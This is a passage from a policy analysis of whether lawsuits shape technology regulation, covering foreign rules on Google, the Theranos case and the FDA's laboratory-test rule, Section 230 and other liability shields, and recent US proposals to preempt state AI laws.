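| Place | First official proposal | Law enacted | Rules extended to Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | December 2020 | September 2022 | September 2023 |
| Britain | March 2019 | May 2024 | October 2025 |
| Japan | April 2022 | June 2024 | March 2025 |

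All three laws passed before Mehta ruled in August 2024, and Europe's passed a year before his trial began, so the American findings can't have prompted any of them. At most, they could have affected how officials applied the laws afterward.

**Europe.** The Digital Markets Act sets fixed rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need to reach customers, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The Commission proposed it eight weeks after the Justice Department sued Google over search, but had been preparing it for most of that year. The law's preamble justifies the rules on the grounds that ordinary EU competition cases come after the harm and require long investigations of complicated facts, and it cites no American court.

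The Commission had learned this largely from Google. It opened an investigation of Google's shopping results in 2010 and did not reach a decision until 2017. In 2018 it fined the company €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search app and paying some of them to install no other. Mehta condemned much of the same conduct six years later. The American appeals court had complained of the same slowness in 2001, but the Antitrust Modernization Commission saw no need for new rules. After a similar experience, European officials concluded that new rules were needed.

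The Commission named Google a gatekeeper on September 6, 2023, six days before the American trial opened. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its own gatekeeper designation, and a European court rejected the challenge in July 2024.

**Britain.** The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for that company alone. A panel of experts appointed by the government recommended something like it in 2019, and the CMA endorsed the idea in a 2020 study. The CMA opened its investigation of Google search in January 2025, five months after Mehta's ruling, but the timing is better explained by the CMA's new powers, which took effect on January 1.

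The CMA designated Google's search services in October 2025. It had followed the American litigation and referred to it in its papers, so Britain comes closest to passing the citation test. But the decision rested on British facts. Google handled more than 90% of UK searches, and over 200,000 British businesses advertised there. The act's tests are about the company's position in the UK, so the CMA could hardly have met them with American evidence.

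Japan's smartphone act covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, and in practice applies to Apple and Google. It grew out of a government study of phone software that published its first policy options in 2022.

A separate Japanese action fits the American timetable better. In October 2023, six weeks after the search trial opened, the Japan Fair Trade Commission announced an investigation of Google's contracts with phone makers. In April 2025 it ordered Google to stop requiring manufacturers to install its search app and browser in return for the app store. The order closely resembles Mehta's ruling of eight months earlier, but it is just as close to the European decision of 2018, and it relied on contracts for phones sold in Japan. It applied ordinary competition law, so it was not a new rule.

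### Comparing the texts

If foreign officials had been copying the American court, their rules for search should resemble its judgment. For the most part they don't.

| Measure | American judgment, 2025 | European Union | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing search data with rivals | Ordered | Required | Not in the first proposals | Not required |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | Refused | Required | Proposed, January 2026 | Required |
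| Ban on favoring Google's own services | Refused | Required | Wider fair-ranking rule proposed | Required |

The one clear match, data sharing, was in European law three years before Mehta ordered it, and the CMA had suggested it in 2020. If anybody borrowed the idea, it was probably the American plaintiffs. Europe also had choice screens before Mehta's ruling. Google has offered them on Android phones there since 2019, and its share of searches there has barely moved. That fits Mehta's view that nobody had shown they help competition, though British and Japanese officials still chose them.

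In January 2026 Britain's CMA also took up an idea that Mehta had rejected as too regulatory, proposing that websites be able to keep their content out of Google's AI-written answers without disappearing from ordinary search results. The CMA could have read his refusal as a warning against the rule or as a sign that only a regulator would impose it, but British publishers had been asking for it anyway.

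From now on, the American record may matter most for data sharing. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what search data Google must share, including whether companies that run chatbots can have it. Mehta had decided four months earlier that they could. The American technical committee is working on related problems, such as how to remove personal details without making the data useless, but its confidentiality rules will prevent it from sharing most of what it learns with the Commission.

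### Advertising technology abroad

Regulators in several countries also pursued Google's advertising business, and most of them began before the American case. France fined the company €220 million in June 2021, and Google promised to make its tools work better with those of competitors. The European Commission opened its own case that month. By June 2023, 15 months before the American trial, it had told Google that only selling part of the business was likely to solve the problem. Canada's Competition Bureau, which had been investigating since at least 2021, sued in November 2024 and asked that Google be made to sell its ad server and exchange, as the Justice Department had.

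The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, five months after Brinkema's ruling. She had condemned much of the same conduct, but her findings did little to protect the Commission from American political pressure. President Trump called the fine unfair the same day and threatened a trade investigation, although his own Justice Department was about to ask Brinkema to break up the same business.

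The plaintiffs in the US case also used evidence from abroad. They told Brinkema that Google had violated remedies ordered by foreign authorities over the same practices, and argued that it would do so again unless she ordered a sale. Montoya reports that Brinkema gave this little weight because she did not think courts should break up a company just to be certain that it will obey the law.

### Outcome levels

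The American response to the two cases is level 1 because of the Senate hearing and the agencies' new preservation letters. The platform bills do not raise it to level 2 because their sponsors wrote them before the trials. The rating should include a note that the two judgments set rules for only one company and are both still under appeal.

Foreign officials' use of the American findings is at level 1, based on the CMA's references to them. It would be at level 2 if the CMA's proposed rules for Google search counted as a response, but those proposals differ from Mehta's judgment on nearly every point where the two overlap. The foreign laws themselves rate higher, but they don't count as a response to the American cases. The Digital Markets Act is at level 4 because it survived ByteDance's challenge, and the British and Japanese acts are at level 3.

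## A criminal trial and agency rules: Theranos

In the suits against Microsoft and Google, the plaintiffs asked judges to change how each company did business. A criminal court can punish a defendant but has no authority over the rest of the industry, so a criminal trial can change an industry's rules only if other officials respond to it.

The best-known technology example is the prosecution of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the Silicon Valley blood-testing company Theranos. A jury convicted her of fraud in January 2022. In May 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that reviews drugs and medical devices, issued a final rule on the kind of test Theranos had sold. This sequence does not show that the trial led to the rule, because the FDA had been trying to regulate these tests since the 1990s. A federal court struck the rule down before laboratories had to meet any of its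 requirements.

### What Theranos sold

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. The company said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. From 2013 it sold tests to the public in Walgreens drugstores, mostly in Arizona, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. Its own machine, the Edison, only ever ran about a dozen of the more than 200 tests the company offered. Theranos ran the rest on ordinary laboratory machines, some of which it had altered to take diluted finger-prick samples.

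A company that sells test kits to laboratories generally has to meet FDA requirements first. Theranos relied on an exception for laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Congress gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1976, but the agency chose not to enforce most of the requirements against these tests. According to the FDA's final rule, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), laboratories at the time mostly made such tests in small numbers for local patients, and the doctors who used the results often worked in the same institution. By the 2010s, large companies were collecting samples nationwide and testing them in one central laboratory.

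Laboratories did have another regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs and certifies and inspects laboratories under a 1988 law. CMS looks at a laboratory's staff and procedures, but it does not examine a test before patients can buy it or check its clinical validity, meaning whether a result correctly identifies the patient's condition. As a result, according to *Regulation Versus Overregulation of LDTs*, a June 2016 alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, federal regulators began reviewing Theranos's results only after patients had received them.

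But Theranos treated the exception as broader than it was. The company collected blood in a tiny tube of its own design and shipped it between states. The FDA considered the tube itself a medical device that the company needed permission to use.

### What the public knew before the trial

| Date | Event | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes its first investigation | The Edison ran only a small share of the tests, and some employees doubted its accuracy |
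| October 2015 | The FDA releases its inspection reports | Theranos was shipping a collection tube that the FDA had not cleared |
| January 2016 | CMS releases its findings on the California laboratory | Its failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy" |
| May to July 2016 | Theranos voids two years of Edison results, and CMS imposes sanctions | CMS moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years |
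| April 2017 | Filings in an investor's lawsuit become public | The investor alleged that Theranos had secretly bought commercial machines and staged demonstrations |
| March 2018 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings civil fraud charges | Theranos had forecast more than $100 million in revenue for 2014 and made little more than $100,000 |
| June 2018 | A grand jury indicts Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani | Prosecutors accused them of defrauding both investors and patients |

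Theranos closed in September 2018, three years before Holmes's trial began. By the time of the trial, a best-selling book, a podcast and a television documentary had covered the story.

The trial produced some new evidence. Holmes testified for seven days and admitted that she had put the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough on reports that Theranos had written itself. A patient described a Theranos result suggesting that she was miscarrying, though her pregnancy turned out to be healthy. These details were vivid, but legislators could already have learned from the 2015 and 2016 inspection reports how Theranos had sold unreliable tests.

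The verdict had even less to do with medical testing. The jury convicted Holmes on four counts that concerned investors, acquitted her on all four that concerned patients and could not agree on the other three. In a separate trial that drew much less attention, a jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to more than 11 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld her conviction in February 2025. Both cases relied mainly on the wire fraud statute, which dates from 1952.

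Regulators inspected Theranos before the prosecution began, although a prosecution can in principle prompt an agency to use powers it has not been using. The FDA's inspectors visited in August 2015, before any article had appeared, and CMS followed in September after a former employee complained. Prosecutors later used the CMS findings as evidence against Holmes.

### A plan older than the scandal

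The FDA said publicly in 1992 that it had authority over laboratory-developed tests. In its 2023 proposal (Federal Register, 2023), the agency dated its first steps on the issue to the late 1990s. Its most ambitious plan before the scandal was draft guidance, published in October 2014, that would have phased in FDA review over several years, starting with the riskiest tests. Theranos was then one of the most admired young companies in the country, and Holmes publicly supported FDA review.

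In November 2015, a month after the first *Journal* article, the FDA published 20 case studies of laboratory tests that had harmed or might have harmed patients. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), whose members develop and run laboratory tests, replied that FDA oversight might have prevented harm in only a few of the cases. It said CMS would arguably have done better than the FDA if it had fully used its existing authority.

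The scandal was at its height in 2016, when CMS sanctioned Theranos. That June, three senior House Democrats wrote to Holmes asking for an explanation. But in November, shortly after the presidential election, the FDA announced that it would not finalize the 2014 guidance. If public anger about Theranos had been enough to bring about FDA review, it would most likely have done so that year.

### The VALID Act

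In March 2020, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Verifying Accurate Leading-edge IVCT Development Act, or VALID Act. (IVCT stands for "in vitro clinical test".) The bill would have put test kits and laboratory-developed tests under one system of FDA oversight, with the closest review for the riskiest. ProPublica describes it as the product of almost ten years of debate and attributes some of its momentum to Theranos and the coronavirus pandemic.

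Supporters of the VALID Act cited Theranos. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argued that the bill could help prevent another Theranos, according to Axios' *VALID Act likely out of omnibus* (2022). But supporters referred to the scandal in general, and it is hard to find any who relied on testimony or exhibits from the trial.

The jury convicted Holmes in the first week of 2022, the year the diagnostics reform bill came closest to passing. Medtech Insight's *Diagnostics Reform Out As Congress Reaches Year-End Omnibus Compromise* notes that the bill failed twice that year. A Senate committee had attached it to legislation renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA, but Congress passed the renewal without it in September. In December, negotiators left it out of the law that funded the government for the following year.

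University-affiliated hospitals were the main obstacle to the bill, because many of them make their own tests and expected heavy new costs. *US FDA sees boost in FY23 proposed budget proposal*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, cites industry sources who said that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State, fought successfully to keep the bill out on those grounds. The head of AdvaMed, a lobbying group for device makers, responded that the country did not need "more Theranos-type tests". AdvaMed's members already had to satisfy the FDA, so they stood to gain if competing laboratories had to as well.

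Laboratories were divided over the bill. The College of American Pathologists and nine other organizations signed a letter supporting legislation that December, according to Dark Daily's *Congress Holds Off on Enabling FDA Regulation of Clinical Laboratory-Developed Tests*. But AMP (2022) applauded the bill's omission and said it would have harmed patients. As with federal privacy law, the dispute was about who would bear the cost of new rules, and Holmes's conviction did not affect whether a university hospital could afford to submit its cancer tests for review.

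### The 2024 rule and its evidence

In the first week of 2023, former FDA officials predicted that the agency would act alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Action on Clinical Diagnostics Poised to Gain Steam in 2023* (2023). The FDA published a proposed rule that October. It proposed adding ten words to the regulation's definition of diagnostic products that count as medical devices, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". It also planned to end the old exception in stages over four years.

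The proposal's explanation of why the rule was needed does not mention Theranos. The FDA relied mainly on studies and on its own experience:

- When 19 laboratories tested identical samples with tests they had made themselves, only 7 reported every result correctly.
- The agency did require laboratories to submit their COVID-19 tests for review. Of the first 125 requests for molecular tests, 82 showed problems with the test's design or with the evidence that it worked.
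- *The New York Times* had found that positive results from some prenatal screening tests were wrong about 85% of the time.

The pandemic evidence was stronger than the Theranos case because it covered dozens of laboratories that nobody had accused of fraud. Some commenters still challenged it, pointing out that laboratories had developed those tests in a rush and with supplies running short. One said the laboratories had sent the FDA minimal data just to get feedback. The agency also conceded that another study it had cited, on tests that guide cancer treatment, did not show that laboratories' tests were worse than FDA-authorized ones.

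The FDA did use lawsuits as evidence for its proposed rule, but it did not use the Theranos prosecution to explain why the rule was needed. The proposal lists six recent civil suits by consumers and shareholders against companies such as Myriad Genetics and Natera, over allegedly misleading statements about their tests. The FDA mostly cited the complaints, which contain allegations, not findings.

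### What opponents said about Theranos

The final rule mentions Theranos in the FDA's reply to critics. Several commenters argued that the company's history showed FDA review would not stop fraud. The agency had cleared a Theranos test for one type of herpes virus in July 2015, and CMS had dealt with the misconduct.

FDA answered that it had based the clearance on data the company supplied, as it normally does. It then found serious problems in the company's applications for other tests and refused to clear them. Less than two months after the one clearance, it sent investigators to every Theranos site. FDA's action led Theranos to stop distributing the collection tube. FDA also alerted CMS, which confirmed violations of the laboratory law. In its reply, FDA described what the regulators did in 2015 and did not mention the trial.

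The FDA's account is a fair defense of its conduct but a weak argument for the rule, because the agency did everything it describes with powers it already had. Other commenters made the more general point that the agency could already go after "bad actors". The FDA agreed that it could do so at any time, but said it was trying to solve a different problem, uncertainty about whether laboratory tests in general gave accurate results.

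A stronger reply is that the FDA found the faults in Theranos's data because the company chose to submit applications. A more cautious fraudster would have kept its tests inside its own laboratory and never applied. The agency had no reliable list of the tests on the market, and laboratories generally did not have to report faulty results to it. The rule would have required laboratories to list their tests and report faulty results, which would have made a future Theranos easier to notice, though perhaps not much harder to start.

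To avoid disrupting patients' care, the FDA decided it would generally not review tests already on sale unless the laboratory changed them significantly. A company like Theranos that was already selling its tests in May 2024 could have kept most of them on the market without review. The FDA's main estimate of the rule's yearly benefits fell from $31.4 billion in the proposal to $3.5 billion in the final version, and its estimate of yearly costs fell from $5.9 billion to $1.3 billion.

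### The court decision

The proposal drew more than 6,500 comments, many disputing the FDA's authority, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*. Within weeks of the final rule, the American Clinical Laboratory Association and one of its member companies sued in federal court in Texas. AMP filed its own suit that August.

The legal question was whether a laboratory test is a device, like a scanner or an artificial hip, or a service that professionals perform. One commenter compared a test to a restaurant meal, where the FDA regulates the pasta but not the cooking. The FDA replied that restaurants are not exempt from its statute and that the definition of a device does not exclude things that laboratories make.

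Judge Sean Jordan ruled for the laboratories on March 31, 2025. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, describes the regulation of laboratory-developed tests as one of the most contested issues in food and drug law for decades. According to Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's LDT Final Rule* (2025), Jordan reasoned mainly that Congress had set up a separate system for laboratory testing in 1988 and put CMS in charge of it. The FDA insisted that it had always had authority over the tests and had chosen not to use it, but leaving most of them alone for almost fifty years probably didn't help its case.

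The first requirements were due to take effect in May 2025, about five weeks after the ruling. The government did not appeal. AABB, an association for blood banks and related services, had opposed the rule. Its *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports that the FDA restored the old wording on September 19, 2025. A final rule can therefore end up changing nothing for an industry, because agencies often give companies a year or more to prepare, and opponents can use that time to get the rule canceled.

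### State laws and securities rules

The state law most closely connected to Theranos helped the company. In April 2015, after Theranos lobbied for the change, Arizona let residents order laboratory tests without a doctor's request. Two years later the state's attorney general used existing consumer protection law to win $4.65 million in refunds for Arizona customers. No state appears to have tightened its laboratory testing rules because of the trial.

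The SEC has not issued a rule requiring private companies to publish audited accounts, even though the jury found that Holmes had lied to investors and Theranos had raised more than $700 million without publishing any. In 2020, while Holmes was awaiting trial, the agency made raising money privately somewhat easier and widened the group of people allowed to invest. It later listed possible changes to private offerings on its agenda but did not propose any before its leadership changed in January 2025. The SEC and the Justice Department did bring fraud cases against the founders of other private companies, but under existing laws.

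### The three tests

The FDA rule fails the sequence test because the agency had published a plan to review laboratory-developed tests a year before the scandal and seven years before the trial. The rule does little better on the citation test. Supporters of the VALID Act used Theranos to help make their case, but the FDA based its argument for the rule on other evidence and discussed Theranos in reply to opponents.

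Other places regulated laboratory-made tests without needing a Theranos trial. Australia extended its device rules in 2010 to tests that laboratories make for their own use. The European Union proposed conditions on such tests in 2012, three years before the scandal, and adopted them in 2017. New York State had long required laboratories to get its approval before using their own tests on New Yorkers, and its officials told the FDA about one they had turned down because of an error that "would have endangered patient safety". Rules tend to follow scandals slightly more often than chance would suggest, but several places had already proposed or adopted this kind of rule before the Theranos scandal.

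### Why a fraud trial gives lawmakers little to use

One way lawsuits affect policy, according to Timothy Lytton, is by presenting a problem as an institution's failure instead of one person's misdeed. A fraud prosecution tends to do the opposite. The prosecutors had to prove that Holmes knew her statements were false, so they spent months on her emails, her promises and her state of mind. The division of responsibility for laboratories between the FDA and CMS was background. The most natural conclusion from the verdict was that Holmes was dishonest, and a legislator can learn nothing from that about the thousands of laboratories with honest directors.

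A conviction also shows that existing law can punish the conduct, much as the government's win against Microsoft suggested that the Sherman Act was adequate. Supporters of new rules can fairly answer that punishment comes too late for patients who have already acted on a wrong result. That is a good argument for checking tests before they are sold, but it doesn't depend on Holmes's trial.

The trial is at level 0 on the outcome scale because no official action can be traced to it. The scandal is at level 2 if the VALID Act counts as a partial response. If it does not, the scandal is at level 1 because of the House Democrats' letter. Rated separately, the FDA's rule reached level 3, but it should not count toward either rating.

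## Laws that protect an industry from lawsuits

Holmes's conviction led to no new rules for laboratories, but other lawsuits have affected legislation more directly, in the defendants' favor. A ruling or a wave of suits alarms an industry, which then persuades lawmakers to limit its liability. Illinois's 2024 cut in biometric privacy damages is a small example. The best-known example is Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from most liability for what their users post.

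### The ruling against Prodigy

In October 1994 an unknown user of Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a bulletin board called "Money Talk". Stratton sued Prodigy for $200 million.

American libel law makes a publisher, such as a newspaper, responsible for what it prints. A distributor, such as a bookstore or library, is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, one of Prodigy's competitors, as a distributor because the company had little or no control over what it carried.

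On May 24, 1995, Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher because of its efforts to moderate its bulletin boards. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and had compared itself to a newspaper. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete posts. Prodigy replied that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. Ain agreed that bulletin boards should generally count as distributors, but he held that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to seek the benefits of editorial control had exposed it to greater liability.

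Under this reasoning, a service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Ain rejected this objection because he expected customers to pay enough for a moderated service to cover the added risk. He also noted that a bill pending in Congress might override his decision.

The ruling came before any trial and did not decide whether Prodigy owed Stratton anything. It did not bind other courts because New York's "Supreme Court" is a trial-level court. Stratton dropped the suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to overturn the ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). Ain nevertheless let the ruling stand.

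### How Congress responded

In June 1995 the Senate voted to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced an alternative on June 30, five weeks after the Prodigy ruling. They wanted online services and parents to filter content, but the ruling had penalized Prodigy for doing so. In the House debate on August 4 (Congressional Record, 1995), Cox listed Prodigy's screening measures and called it "backward" that they had led to stricter liability. The House adopted the proposal by 420 votes to 4, and it became Section 230 when President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on February 8, 1996, less than nine months after the ruling.

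Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material objectionable. Neither protection blocks federal criminal prosecution or intellectual property claims.

The second part alone would not have fully answered Cox's complaint about moderation, because Stratton had sued over a post that Prodigy left up. The first part gives online services much more protection than the old rule gives distributors such as bookstores. In 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that this part protects a service even if the service knows about a defamatory post and doesn't remove it. In the social media trials of 2026, plaintiffs avoided this protection by suing over the design of the apps instead of the posts.

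The Prodigy case meets the attribution tests better than the privacy, antitrust and Theranos cases do. Congress was already working on an internet bill, but Cox and Wyden wrote their proposal after the ruling. The official report on the final bill lists overruling the Prodigy decision as one of the section's specific purposes, which is about the strongest citation possible. The comparison test is less conclusive. The European Union also protected hosting services, in 2000, but only until they learn that material is illegal. The United States would probably have adopted some protection without the ruling, though perhaps not such a broad one.

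New York's courts might also have solved the problem themselves. In 1999 the state's highest court applied ordinary libel law and held that Prodigy was not the publisher of messages an impostor had sent over its service. By then Congress had replaced one trial judge's questionable reading of state law with a national rule that has lasted thirty years.

The Prodigy case is at level 4 on the outcome scale because Section 230 has survived constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court struck down the same act's indecency rules in 1997.

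### The Y2K Act of 1999

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Business groups expected many lawsuits against the makers of software and equipment, and some forecasts of the legal cost reached $1 trillion. A few customers had already sued, including a Michigan produce store whose cash registers crashed when shoppers paid with cards expiring in 2000.

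The Y2K Act, which Clinton signed on July 20, 1999, limited lawsuits over computer failures caused by the year 2000 date change. Before suing, a plaintiff had to notify the company and wait 30 days, or 90 if the company offered to fix the problem. Most defendants were liable only for their own share of the harm, whereas older rules could make one company pay for all of it. The act also capped punitive damages against small businesses. It did not cover personal injuries or failures that occurred after 2002.

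Few serious failures occurred, so the act was rarely needed. It reached level 3, mostly in response to suits that lawyers predicted rather than suits that customers had won.

### The gun makers' law of 2005

Starting in 1998, more than thirty cities and counties sued gun makers, arguing that careless sales practices supplied guns to criminals and that the companies should help pay for policing and medical care. State legislatures soon began to block such suits, and members of Congress introduced the first federal bills to do the same in 1999. President George W. Bush signed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act on October 26, 2005.

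The act bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products, and it required courts to dismiss cases already under way. It still allows some claims, such as those over defective guns or a company's knowing violation of a gun sales or marketing law. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to win a $73 million settlement from Remington's insurers in 2022.

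The sequence and citation tests both suggest that the lawsuits led to the act. The federal bills came after the first city suits, and Congress listed the suits among its reasons in the text of the act. Federal appeals courts have upheld the act, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court relied on it when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers. This puts the city suits at level 4, though the result was the opposite of what the cities wanted.

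### Why shields pass, and whether they should

Prodigy, the software makers and the gun makers each faced a large, foreseeable cost and belonged to an industry that could organize. The people who would lose the right to sue were scattered, and many had no reason to lobby because they had not yet been hurt. The companies could also persuade legislators with no stake in the industry by arguing that the suits were unfair. Cox said the law was punishing a service for behaving well. Supporters of the Y2K Act warned that legal fees would use up money needed for repairs, and the gun makers objected to paying for other people's crimes.

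The best argument for these laws is that the threat of a suit can change conduct even when the suit is weak. A company that expects to win may still be unable to afford the defense, and a small online service might close its forum instead of hiring lawyers. A single trial judge or jury can also set policy for a national business, which elected legislators are better placed to do. A statute passed by both houses of Congress has the democratic approval that critics say regulation by lawsuit lacks.

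The first argument against these laws is that when victims can't sue, they or the public pay for the harm. The company also loses a reason to be careful, and a suit that a judge must dismiss early never reaches discovery, where internal files might have shown how careful the company was. Congress may also be legislating when it knows least about the industry. When it passed Section 230 in 1996, it was thinking of bulletin boards, not of software that chooses what a billion people see.

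Some of these objections depend on how lawmakers write the protection. The Y2K Act delayed and limited suits without banning them, and it covered a problem with a known end date. Section 230 has no expiry date, and Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. As its defenders would argue, many useful websites that depend on users' posts probably could not have grown without it, but that doesn't show that they needed protection for posts they knew to be defamatory.

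### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Section 230 probably does not cover what a chatbot writes, because the company's own system produces the text. Cox and Wyden have both said they did not intend it to. AI companies therefore have a reason to want new protection. Congress could override state statutes on AI or limit lawsuits against AI companies. Proposals to override state statutes have got much further.

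In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. That November, Republican leaders sought to attach a similar block to the annual defense bill, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had helped defeat the first attempt, suggested that industry lobbying was behind the second, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas also opposed it. In December, congressional leaders left the block out of the defense bill after objections from state lawmakers, parents, unions and religious leaders, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

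The gun makers had not faced such broad opposition within the party that usually supported them. State legislators also have a direct interest in keeping their powers, so the people who would lose from preemption of AI laws are much better organized than future libel victims were in 1995.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel state statutes by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, his administration's legislative framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* distinguishes this protection from Section 230,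 which concerns whether a service counts as the publisher of other people's content.

### The House draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development covers what a developer does before deploying a model. A state could not, for example, require its own safety test during training, but it could still regulate how businesses use the finished model.

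The draft would protect developers from lawsuits less than its critics sometimes suggest. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it expressly preserves laws of general application and common-law remedies, so an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence. If anything, private lawsuits would matter more during the three years when states would have fewer ways to act before a harm occurred.

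In return for preemption, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to a federal center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The companies would also have to hire federally licensed auditors, who would be immune from claims over losses caused by the models they audited. Without that immunity, few firms might take on the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But an auditor that can't be sued over such losses has less reason to be strict, so the threat of losing its license would have to keep it strict.

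Groups on both sides of the debate criticized the draft. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing it as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to guard against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any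 committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Neither the House draft nor the Senate proposal had become law by early December, and this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a true liability shield on June 12, 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil suits over errors its AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The immunity depends on several conditions:

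- The developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and safeguards.
- It must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, with a written reason each time.
- It must tell professionals about the product's known limits and ways of failing.
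- It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way of failing. It would lose the immunity for later harm that a missed update caused.

Suppose a doctor relies on an AI tool that overlooks a dangerous drug interaction. The patient could sue the doctor but normally not the developer. If the developer had known about the fault for two months without disclosing it, and the failure to disclose led to the injury, the patient could sue both. The patient could also sue the developer for recklessness or fraud.

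Lummis denied that the bill gives "blanket immunity", according to PYMNTS, and its conditions support her. It would make public some material that plaintiffs now need discovery to get, but not the internal emails that have mattered most in other technology cases. Its main weakness is its definition of an error, which includes false output whose harm a reasonable developer could have foreseen. The bill would therefore excuse ordinary carelessness by developers who had met its documentation requirements. It covers only professional use, so it would not protect companies sued over consumer chatbots.

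The American Institute of Physics' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* recorded no cosponsors for the bill, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. It too will expire in January unless Congress passes it. Some members of Congress have instead proposed bills that would make AI companies easier to sue.

### The reasons sponsors give

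Supporters of preemption mostly cite state legislation as the reason for it. In November 2025, Trump complained of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and the White House used the same argument for its framework. According to Digital Health Insights, state legislators introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2025, and at least 18 states enacted substantive AI laws before Congress acted. The House draft instead justifies preemption as leaving room for a federal system of testing and oversight.

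Supporters of limits on AI liability describe lawsuits mainly as a future danger. The White House framework warned of "open-ended liability" leading to "excessive litigation". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the technology industry praised the framework's limits on developers' liability under state law. Lummis's findings say unclear liability is slowing the use of AI in the professions, but they name no lawsuit, ruling or state law.

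The argument about future litigation resembles the one for the Y2K Act, except that in 1999 the industry knew the date the trouble would start. The RISE Act is at level 2 as a bill, but neither that rating nor the preemption proposals can be attributed to a trial. Congress has not yet set out to reverse a ruling against an AI company, as it did with the ruling against Prodigy.

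## Court orders and settlements that act as rules: the social media trials of 2026

Section 230 did not protect Meta from two lawsuits over children's use of social media that juries decided in March 2026. By the end of August, the company faced a judge's order in New Mexico and a ten-year settlement with most of the other states, both of which set detailed rules for teenagers' accounts. Campaigners for such rules had long cited the 1998 tobacco settlement as their model.

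### The tobacco settlement of 1998

In the 1990s state governments sued the cigarette makers to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Four states settled on their own for about $40 billion. The other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies in November 1998. The companies promised about $206 billion over 25 years, with payments continuing after that, and accepted limits on how they did business:

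- They gave up cartoon characters, billboards, advertisements on public transport, and clothing that carried cigarette brands.
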